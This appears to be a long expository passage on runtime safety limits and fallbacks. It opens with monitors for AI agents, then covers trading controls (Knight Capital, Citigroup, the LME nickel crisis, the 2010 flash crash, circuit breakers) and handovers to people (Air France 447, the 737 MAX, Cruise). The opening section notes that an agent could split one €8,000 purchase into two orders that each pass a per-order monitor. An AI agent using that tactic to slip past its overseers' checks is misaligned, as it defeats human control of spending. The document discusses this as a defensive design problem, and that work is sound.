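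The approval rule works because a purchase can usually wait an hour for a manager. If an action can't wait, the monitor has to allow or refuse it without waiting for a person, as brokers' systems do when they check share orders before sending them to an exchange. Refusal is often harmless, but it can do damage when a task is partly finished. If an agent deletes an old set of records and the monitor then stops it from writing the new set, the company is worse off than if the agent had done nothing. To prevent this, the monitor would have to check both steps together before allowing the first.

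Actions can also be acceptable individually but harmful in combination, as with the simulated cars that drove safely into restricted areas. An agent could spend €8,000 by placing two orders of €4,000, and a monitor that checked each order separately would approve both. The rule has to cover the total, and the monitor needs a record of past orders, including those from any other agents working on the same task. Restricting the agent's tools makes this easier. If the agent can spend money only through one purchasing system, the monitor only has to watch that system.

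For actions that no simple rule covers, developers often use another AI model as the monitor. Koch cites a test called WebGuard in which leading models, without special safeguards, recognised fewer than 60 per cent of high-risk actions on websites. A system called ToolSafe reduced harmful tool use under attack by an average of 65 per cent. These monitors can reduce harm, but they lack the guarantee that Simplex offers because they are themselves learned components that nobody has proved correct. Nobody has yet tested Koch's own method in practice, but its advice to reserve automatic checks for clear rules is sound, since a company can thoroughly test a spending limit or a list of approved suppliers before it gives an agent access to its money.

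## Order limits, kill switches and trading halts in financial markets

A share order passes through several computers between a trader's screen and the exchange, and any of them can reject it if it breaks a preset limit. An order that gets through may trade in less than a millisecond, and the firm usually cannot reverse the trade. Brokers therefore check orders before sending them. Exchanges also have their own limits, which can halt trading in one share or a whole market.

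### Checks on an order's path

A trader or customer enters an order in an *order management system*. If the order is large, an algorithm divides this *parent order* into many small *child orders* to reduce its effect on the price. A *router* then chooses an exchange for each child order and sends it there. Firms can put checks at every stage.

| Check | Usual place | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
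| Price check | Order entry and router | An order priced too far from the current market |
| Size check | Order entry and router | A single order for too many shares or too much money |
| Duplicate check | After the router | Repeated orders for shares the firm has already traded |
| Capital limit | Last step before the exchange | Orders that would take a customer's or the firm's total exposure too high |
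| Kill switch | Last step, or at the exchange | All further orders |

A check cannot catch an error that arises after it. Suppose a customer orders 500 shares and a faulty router sends that order a thousand times. The size check at order entry passes it, because 500 shares is a reasonable amount, and a size check on each child order passes them all for the same reason. A duplicate check after the router would catch the fault. For every parent order, it requires that

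shares already traded + shares in open child orders ≤ shares ordered

A check against a capital limit also has to count open orders. A firm with a $10 million limit that holds $8 million of shares and has $5 million of buy orders waiting at exchanges will hold $13 million if they all trade. A check that counts only completed trades would let the firm send even more orders. The limit also needs a margin for delay. If a faulty program buys $2 million of shares a second and the firm's record of its position is three seconds out of date, the firm will overshoot its limit by $6 million.

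A kill switch stops new orders and usually cancels pending ones, but it cannot undo completed trades. A firm that has bought one stock but not yet sold another to offset the risk is still exposed, even when the switch works as intended.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made several of these checks compulsory in 2010 with Rule 15c3-5. Brokers must have controls designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, break price or size limits, or appear to be duplicates. Each broker's chief executive must certify its controls every year.

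The European Union's more detailed rules for algorithmic trading firms, known as RTS 6, require firms to limit the price, value and volume of their orders, the number of messages they send, and the number of times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. When an algorithm reaches its repeat limit, the system disables it until a designated employee turns it back on. RTS 6 also requires a kill function that can cancel all of a firm's unexecuted orders, and alerts that reach staff within five seconds of a problem. Staff may release a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, after risk managers verify it and a designated person approves it.

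### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a limit

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after accidentally reactivating a program it had stopped using nine years earlier. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

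The program, Power Peg, was part of Knight's router. It originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counting function elsewhere in the router's code, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it. In 2012, programmers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. To activate the new code, they reused Power Peg's old flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order. They intended to delete Power Peg at the same time.

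A technician installing the new code missed one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work. When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it could no longer detect when an order was complete.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had to buy back $3.15 billion of other shares it had sold.

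Knight's staff could have found the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of employees, each containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

At the opening, senior employees noticed a large position building in an account that temporarily held unmatched trades. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The main monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. When trading was heavy, the tool also fell behind and its figures became inaccurate.

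Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. An automatic $2 million limit would have stopped the router within about a second. A person who took five minutes to notice the problem and disconnect the router would have let through about $740 million, a ninth of the final amount. Staff had enough time to stop the loss themselves if Knight had given them a clear alarm and told them when to disconnect.

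Knight's technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedures for staff to follow during a serious incident, and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

The SEC also concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the failure. A duplicate check after the router would have been more useful still, because it would have worked whatever caused the extra orders. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had accidentally used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether others could send bad orders. It paid a $12 million penalty for the 2012 failure in what the SEC (2013) described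 as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings in one box

Knight's staff had no automatic limit to override. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business could dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's markets regulator.

The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index, instead of the field for value. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so the system created a basket of sell orders worth $444 billion. The trader then checked another field, which normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. An external data feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on.

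A pop-up box then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were *soft blocks*, which a trader can override. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the British regulator that oversees the safety of banks, counts 65 hard blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without reading the whole list. A final box showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

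| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Original basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped them at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them (missing data or closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

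Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the orders, about 14 minutes after entering them. European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The algorithm was spreading the sales over the day to get a better average price, which gave the trader time to notice an unexpected position on a risk screen and trace it to the mistake. The damage would probably have been far worse if the algorithm had sold faster.

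The automatic checks stopped most of the $444 billion, but Citigroup's London desk lacked the one most suited to this error. Since 2013, the New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket, which was $4 billion by 2022. The FCA found that the same limit in London would have cancelled every order. London had only a soft warning at $100 million, which could not show the basket's value because of the missing market data. The missing data had therefore weakened both the displayed value and the warning, making this a common-cause failure.

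A separate control suspended trading in a share when its price moved more than a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. Staff had raised this limit from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when markets became volatile at the start of the pandemic, and nobody had reviewed it since. At 15 per cent, the control suspended only eight orders. Citigroup restored the 5 per cent limit four days after the accident.

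The team responsible for watching for errors was on leave that morning, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. It was busy answering clients' questions about why the market had fallen. A separate monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and its operators e-mailed about the other eight 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. The two regulators fined Citigroup about £61.6 million in total.

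Soft blocks are useful for unusual orders that are often legitimate, but a trader who sees hundreds of warnings in one list will struggle to find the important one. A better design is a hard limit, set well above any normal trade, that someone other than the trader is authorised to raise. A $4 billion limit would not block a $58 million order, so the risk of stopping legitimate trades is a weak argument against such a limit.

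### The London Metal Exchange: staff who switched off the limits

The London Metal Exchange (LME) refused orders outside two kinds of price band. Its *dynamic* bands moved with each new order and were mainly meant to catch typing errors and faulty algorithms. Its much wider *static* bands were meant to slow large price movements of any kind.

The LME's dynamic and static price bands both had normal, wide and wider settings. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), the LME calculated the bands from a fixed dollar range within which firms could not cancel mistaken trades. The dynamic band was 1, 1.5 or 2 times this range, and the static band was five times the dynamic band. If the range was $200, for example, the widest dynamic band would be $400 and the widest static band $2,000.

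On 7 March 2022, the price of nickel for delivery in three months rose so fast that it hit the static band, which had never happened before with any metal. Staff in Hong Kong, who ran the market during the London night, widened the band's maximum from $2,350 to $6,000 so that trading could continue. By the evening the price had reached $50,300, more than 65 per cent higher than at the start of the day.

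The next morning, the system was still rejecting orders, and traders were asking the Hong Kong team to let their orders through. The team switched the bands off at about 4:49 London time, with nickel at $60,000. The price passed $101,000 less than 80 minutes later. The LME suspended the nickel market at 8:15 and cancelled all of that day's trades, and a court later ruled that it had acted lawfully, according to Macfarlanes' *FCA fines London Metal Exchange in first enforcement action against RIE*.

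The Hong Kong staff followed their LME training. They believed their job was to stop errors and let genuine trades through, and nobody had taught them that genuine trades could also make a market disorderly. Staff had been suspending price bands in busy markets since at least March 2021. An internal report that year mentioned the risk, but the LME had no written policy on the practice. Senior managers in London spent hours dealing with the crisis on 8 March 2022 without realising that the price bands were suspended.

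Nuclear operators may only add protection during an emergency, but at the LME two junior employees, or sometimes one, could remove all the automatic protection when it was most needed. Exchanges must be able to move a price band when there is real news, because otherwise the band would prevent trading at the correct price. Someone who knows what else is happening in the market should make that decision, and the system should restore the band automatically after a short time.

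It is less clear how much the price bands would have helped. Clifford Chance's *FCA LME Fine Highlights Disorderly Market Control Weaknesses* (2025) explains that the FCA found that changing and suspending the bands let the price rise much faster than it otherwise would have, but did not need to decide whether they would have been adequate. The LME pointed out in its response that the FCA had not found the bands capable of preventing the disorder. The main cause of the rise was the interaction between the LME's market and large private contracts made outside it, which the exchange could not see. The bands could not have removed those positions, but they could have given managers time to learn about them.

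The LME now stops the price of nickel from moving more than 15 per cent from the previous day's close, so after a close of $50,000 it could not trade above $57,500. The exchange also collects weekly reports on large private positions, and the FCA introduced rules in 2025 to deal with the risks those positions create. The LME had never told the market that its static bands existed. A revised EU directive, which member states had to put into national law by September 2025, requires EU exchanges to publish the principles behind the limits they use to halt or restrict trading.

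### The crash of 6 May 2010

Limits inside one firm cannot protect a market when the danger comes from many firms reacting to each other. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies lost about 1,000 points in a few minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen.

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 began in *futures*, contracts to buy or sell something at a later date for a price agreed now. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, gives the official explanation. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the sequence of events.

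| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A fund manager starts an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | The futures price falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell; the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | CME's automatic stop pauses E-mini trading |
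| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| 2:51 | The selling algorithm finishes, in a rising market |

The fund manager had set the algorithm to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This created a feedback loop. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, the algorithm sold 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 20,000, the algorithm sold 1,800, although there were no more real buyers than before. A price limit on the parent order would have broken the loop. The same fund manager had earlier sold a similar amount over five hours, using a combination of manual and automatic selling.

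Many investors place *stop-loss orders*, which tell the exchange to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. CME's automatic stop was designed to guard against this. According to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011), it pauses the market when these orders would otherwise lead to trades outside a set price range. During the pause, traders may enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange does not match them.

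A five-second pause is too short for most people to reconsider an investment, but algorithms can place thousands of orders in that time. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with starting the recovery by giving traders the chance to supply badly needed orders. The fall ended at the pause, which supports this claim. But CME was judging its own system, and the pause is triggered only by an exceptionally fast fall, which might have been about to end anyway.

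*The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) offers another possible reason for the recovery. The researchers examined every change in the E-mini order book to the millisecond, along with reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500. Some of those reports arrived later and later as the crash developed. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labelling the trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have stayed away because they could not trust the data, and returned once they could tell which prices were old. The researchers call this explanation preliminary and do not rule out that the pause was also necessary.

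Researchers also disagree about the cause of the crash:

- **The large sale.** Aldrich and colleagues found the official account consistent with their data, and built a simulation in which a large sale in a nervous market produces a similar crash.
- **False orders.** In 2015, American prosecutors accused the London trader Navinder Sarao of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he did not intend to complete, as Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* reports. Sarao pleaded guilty to market manipulation in 2016. Aldrich and colleagues nevertheless considered it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash, because they found almost no link between orders so far from the market price and later price movements.
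- **High-frequency trading.** Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. This makes it less likely that a sudden change in their behaviour started the crash, but an unchanged strategy can still make a fall worse.
- **Broken links between markets.** Normally, traders who see a low price in one market buy there and sell in another, which connects a large seller to buyers elsewhere. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offer what they call suggestive evidence that this trading broke down. According to INSEAD Knowledge, prices on different exchanges had already diverged before the crash, and the shares where this happened first were also the first to crash.

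These explanations can all be partly true, because a large sale does more damage when buyers in other markets cannot reach it. There is strong evidence that the sale was a major cause, but the evidence on the pause is weaker because nobody can observe what would have happened that afternoon without it.

The pause also applied only to futures. While the E-mini was recovering, many individual shares collapsed. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 to one cent in about three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. The one-cent price came from a *stub quote*, an offer far from the market price that a dealer places only to satisfy a rule that it must always quote a price. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60 per cent away from those before the crash.

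Trading firms' own safety systems contributed to this second collapse. Many of these systems stopped trading automatically when prices moved too fast, and people then had to assess whether the data were wrong, how much risk their firms were carrying, and whether the exchanges would cancel trades. Stopping was sensible for each firm, but so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers left.

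### How American price bands work

Regulators first responded with a rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. The rule took effect only after the bad trades had happened, and one mistaken trade could pause trading in a share that had no other problem. In 2013, exchanges began to replace the rule with price bands under the Limit Up-Limit Down plan.

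The reference price *R* is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes, and exchanges update it only when it has changed by at least 1 per cent. If the permitted movement is *b*, trading must stay between

*R*(1 − *b*) and *R*(1 + *b*)

For most of the day, *b* is 5 per cent for large companies' shares and 10 per cent for most others. It is larger for shares priced at $3 or less, and it doubles for large companies' shares in the last 25 minutes of trading.

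Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $40 over the past five minutes, so the price band runs from $38 to $42. A faulty program that offers shares at one cent can sell them only for $38 or more, so the bands would have prevented Accenture's one-cent trades. If any of the shares offered at $38 are still for sale after 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading for five minutes and reopens with an auction. A reactor trip similarly requires a condition to last for a set time.

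The bands follow the price, so a share can fall a long way without triggering a pause if it falls slowly enough. If a share starts at $100 and falls steadily by $1 a minute, with trades spread evenly over time, it is at $90 after ten minutes. The average price over the last five minutes is $92.50, so the lower limit is about $87.90 and trading continues. Even if the reference price is slightly out of date because of the 1 per cent rule, the limit stays below $90. The share would need to fall roughly twice as fast to reach the limit.

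This is intentional, because prices have to move when there is real news, but it means that bands cannot replace controls inside a firm. Knight's trades accounted for more than half the volume in 37 shares whose prices moved by over 10 per cent. A 10 per cent movement spread evenly over 45 minutes would be far too slow to trigger today's bands.

### When the whole market stops

A separate rule halts all American share trading when the S&P 500 falls too far below the previous day's close. If the index closed at 5,000, the levels would be:

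| Fall from previous close | Index level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | 4,650 | A 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 pm |
| 13 per cent | 4,350 | Another 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 pm |
| 20 per cent | 4,000 | Trading ends for the day |

The crash of 6 May 2010 did not reach the thresholds for a halt then in force, which began at a 10 per cent fall in the Dow. Regulators later lowered the thresholds and switched to the S&P 500, which covers more companies. The S&P 500 fell more than 8 per cent below its previous close during the crash, so the same fall would trigger a halt under the present rule.

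Economists have long worried that a halt could cause the fall it is meant to stop. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. Suppose an investor needs to sell today. Selling now costs *d*, because the price is already low. Waiting is free unless a halt traps the investor, which has a probability *q* and would cost *c*. The investor should sell now if

*q* × *c* > *d*

If being trapped by a halt would cost an investor $3 a share and selling now costs 50 cents, the investor sells once the chance of a halt exceeds one in six. The sale pushes the price closer to the threshold and makes a halt more likely, which leads some other investors to sell too. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Traders who expect it may also buy before the price reaches the threshold, hoping for a rebound, so the theory alone does not show how strong the effect will be.

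In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main index of large companies fell 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7 per cent. The index reached both thresholds on the first day of trading under the rule. On 7 January, it fell 5 per cent within about 15 minutes, and its loss reached 7 per cent almost immediately after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

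When trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day, so investors had a strong reason to sell immediately. In the United States, six points separate the first two thresholds, and only the last one ends trading for the day. China's experience fits the magnet theory well but does not prove it. Prices might have dropped sharply even without the rule, because investors were also worried about the falling yuan and the end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders.

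Market-wide halts stopped American stock trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. The S&P 500 did not reach the 13 per cent threshold on any of those days, although it closed 12 per cent down on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended, and found no significant magnet effect, in which investors rush to trade before a halt. However, the members were judging a system they helped to run. The evidence is also limited because three of the four halts came within minutes of the opening, after a night of bad news, so investors had little time to rush ahead of them. The halts did no obvious harm, but it is hard to say how much lower the market would have gone without them.

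Halts in individual shares worked less well on 24 August 2015. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares). Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, many shares opened late and halts interrupted trading in the funds, so traders could not tell what the funds were worth or easily offset their risks. Some funds' prices fell far below the value of their holdings. The halts probably prolonged the problem, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the late openings. Exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a halt, with longer pauses when buyers' and sellers' prices are still far apart.

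The cryptocurrency market has no trading halts that apply across all exchanges. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, Bitcoin fell more than 10 per cent within hours. Many traders had borrowed to increase their bets. Someone who puts up $10,000 to hold $100,000 of Bitcoin loses the whole deposit if the price falls 10 per cent, so the exchange automatically sells the position before that happens. This protects the exchange, but the added selling can force the closure of other traders' positions. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of these forced closures in about a day, and the true figure may be higher because some exchanges report only part of them.

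A pause might have given traders time to add money or place new buy orders. But if only one crypto exchange had stopped trading, prices would have kept falling on the others, and its customers would have faced the same forced sales when it reopened. American share and futures exchanges can halt together because they have agreed on the same index and thresholds, which regulators can enforce.

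## Fallback states and the return of control to people

Designers have to decide in advance what a system will do when it can no longer work normally. An exchange can stay closed after a trading halt until its staff understand what went wrong, but an aircraft at 35,000 feet has to keep flying while its crew find out. Many designers choose to return control to a person, who then takes over in conditions that were already too difficult for the machine, often with less help from automation than usual.

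### Stopping safely and carrying on

Many systems fall between fail-safe ones, such as a lift whose brakes clamp the guide rails, and fail-operational ones, such as an aircraft's flight controls. A car classed as fail-safe still needs some fail-operational equipment, because stopping in the fast lane of a motorway isn't safe and the car has to keep working until it reaches a better place. Even if it simply stops in its lane, a car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking gently at 3 metres per second squared needs 10 seconds and 150 metres. Its brakes, steering and at least one sensor have to keep working despite the original fault for those 10 seconds, and for longer if the car has to change lanes first.

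Engineers use four main kinds of fallback, often in combination. In *stepwise degradation*, the system drops some functions and keeps the rest. The flight control computers of an Airbus normally work in *normal law*, in which they prevent a stall however hard the pilot pulls back. If they lose reliable data, they change to *alternate law*, which has fewer protections. After further failures they change to *direct law*, in which the stick moves the control surfaces directly. Each step depends on fewer sensors and demands more of the pilots.

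*Last-value hold* means using the last good measurement for a short time, as the computers on Qantas Flight 72 did for 1.2 seconds. It works for quantities that change slowly. Suppose a car's radar fails and the software calculates the gap to the vehicle ahead using that vehicle's last measured speed. If the vehicle starts to brake at 5 metres per second squared at that moment, the real gap is 2.5 metres shorter than the calculated one after one second, and 22.5 metres shorter after three. Designers therefore need a time limit on the hold and another fallback to follow it.

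A *controlled stop* brings the machine to rest in a planned way. Developers of driverless cars call the resulting state a *minimal risk condition*, because stopping on a public road always leaves some risk.

In a *handover*, the system passes control to a person. People are an attractive last resort because they can deal with situations nobody planned for, but drivers in takeover studies needed several seconds just to begin responding. A handover is safe only if something else protects the system until the person has understood the situation. For example, a car could start slowing down as soon as it asks the driver to take over, and stop if the driver does not respond.

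### What a fallback needs

The system must be able to reach its fallback from wherever it is when the fault occurs. A twin-engined airliner that loses one engine over an ocean must be able to reach an airport on the remaining engine, so regulators limit how far from a suitable airport such aircraft may fly. This limit is part of the fallback, although it applies before anything has failed.

The fallback must also be safe in its surroundings. A car can stop safely in a car park but not on a railway crossing. To select a safe fallback, the software needs information about the car's surroundings, but the fault may have removed that information.

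Developers have to test the fallback as thoroughly as normal operation, which is hard because the fallback rarely runs. Suppose a fleet of cars drives 10 million kilometres and enters its fallback once every 500,000. The developers will have seen it run 20 times. Even if it worked every time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. They would have to trigger the fallback deliberately, from many starting conditions, and include the other alarms and failures that would accompany a real fault. A person who serves as the fallback needs this practice too.

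### Air France 447: four minutes to understand

An airliner measures its speed through the air with pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest eight minutes earlier and left two copilots in charge. Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, according to BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The aircraft had three probes, but all were exposed to the same ice.

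When the airspeed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed from normal to alternate law. The crew now had to fly by hand, and the computers would no longer prevent a stall.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects, followed by automatic thrust; the aircraft rolls right, and the pilot flying steers left and pulls the nose up |
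| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says, "we've lost the speeds" |
| 2:10:36 | The left speed display becomes correct again after 29 seconds; the aircraft has climbed about 2,000 feet and lost about 50 knots |
| 2:10:51 | A continuous stall warning begins; the pilot flying applies full thrust and pulls the nose up |
| 2:11:37 | The other copilot takes control, and the pilot flying takes it back almost at once |
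| 2:11:42 | The captain returns; the stall warning soon stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was in level flight at a normal speed. If the crew had kept the pitch and thrust roughly unchanged, the aircraft would probably have flown on safely until the airspeed readings returned. Air France had a procedure for unreliable readings, but the crew never connected it with what they were seeing. The pilot flying moved the stick rapidly from side to side and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, while his colleague read out fault messages in what BEA calls "a disorganized manner".

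Only 46 seconds passed between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning. Under Britain's thirty-minute rule for nuclear plants, analysts would not count on any human action in that time.

The stall warning then became misleading. The computers ignored the angle of attack when measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the designers did not consider the readings valid below that speed. The warning therefore stopped after 54 seconds, while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. About half a minute later, the pilot flying pushed the nose down, which was correct. The speed readings became valid again and the warning restarted. Anyone relying on the warning could easily have concluded that pushing down was a mistake.

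All three pilots had practised handling unreliable speed readings in a simulator during the previous training season. But BEA found that the copilots had not been trained in that procedure, or in flying by hand, at high altitude. The designers' fallback was for people to fly the aircraft in alternate law, but the airline had not prepared the copilots to do this at cruising altitude.

### The convictions of Airbus and Air France

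The BEA investigates accidents to improve safety and does not assign blame. French courts have spent 17 years deciding who was to blame. A lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023. It found that they had made mistakes, but that nobody could prove these had caused the crash. Prosecutors had asked that court to drop the charges, but on 26 November 2025 they requested convictions (Bir, *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*, 2026). On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000 (AFP, *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash*, 2026).

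According to AP's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict*, Air France was accused of not training crews for iced probes, and Airbus of not doing enough to warn airlines urgently or ensure such training. Both companies had known about weaknesses in the probes before the crash. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* adds that European regulators had studied earlier icing events and confirmed how serious the failure was, but decided not to require new probes.

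The appeal court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This goes further than the BEA's report, which includes the pilots' control inputs among the events that led to the crash. The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes in which the pilots acted. That reasoning seems right for any planned handover, because a company that relies on people as the fallback has some control over how well they will perform. Both companies said they would appeal, so the convictions may not stand.

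### The Boeing 737 MAX: pilots in the safety calculation

Air France's pilots took over after an automatic system had disconnected. On the Boeing 737 MAX, pilots had to counteract an automatic system that was still active, and Boeing's safety analysis depended on how fast they would respond.

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was too large, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

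Boeing considered this acceptable because it expected the pilots to recognise the unwanted movement and correct it, either with the trim switches on the control wheel or by cutting the power to the stabiliser motor. According to a 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives, the analysis allowed them four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. At low speed, MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second for up to 9.3 seconds, so a pilot would have to undo about 1.1 degrees of movement after four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees after ten. If the pilot corrected the movement but the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS started again five seconds later.

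The House committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic.

In a 2019 safety report, the NTSB identified a further problem with the tests behind the analysis. Boeing had moved the stabiliser in the simulator without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement. In a real aircraft, that fault also makes one pilot's control column shake to warn of a stall and triggers messages that the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree. A real crew would therefore have several problems to recognise from the first moments of flight, not just the one the test pilots faced.

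Three crews faced this fault in airline service:

- On 28 October 2018, the crew of a Lion Air flight to Jakarta cut the power to the stabiliser after several activations and finished the journey. A third pilot was travelling in the cockpit and helped them.
- The next day, the captain of Lion Air Flight 610, on the same aircraft, countered MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. All 189 people on board died.
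- On 10 March 2019, the first officer of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 called for the power to be cut about 35 seconds after the first activation. By then, the aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots could not move the stabiliser with the manual wheel. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

The NTSB concluded that none of these crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Indonesia's investigators found that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but proved wrong.

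The NTSB later argued that the Ethiopian crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the existing procedures, and criticised the Ethiopian report for including too little about how the crew flew. The first Lion Air crew's success supports the argument that recovery was possible. But a safety analysis has to show that ordinary crews will recover nearly every time, and only one of the three crews that faced this emergency survived, with a third pilot's help.

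Before the FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and stay inactive if they disagree. It now activates only once each time the angle becomes too large, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. The redesign makes the emergency much less likely, and the simulator training that the FAA also required gives pilots practice with the alerts that would accompany it.

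### Cruise: a safe stop in the wrong place

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driving seat to take over, so its developers have to rely on controlled stops and on staff who give advice remotely.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

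Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and published their findings in January 2024. The car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs, but the software did not detect that she was under the car. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after many kinds of collision, to avoid causing another one. The manoeuvre could have covered up to 100 feet, but it ended early because a wheel was turning abnormally against the woman's leg, and the software classified this as a mechanical fault.

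The car could reach its fallback state, and the software carried out the manoeuvre as written. But the fallback was dangerous in those surroundings, and the software lacked the information to recognise this. Cruise could have allowed for that uncertainty with the threshold used earlier for false trips. If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, a car should move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below about one in 1,000. After a collision with a pedestrian who has disappeared from view, the chance is far higher.

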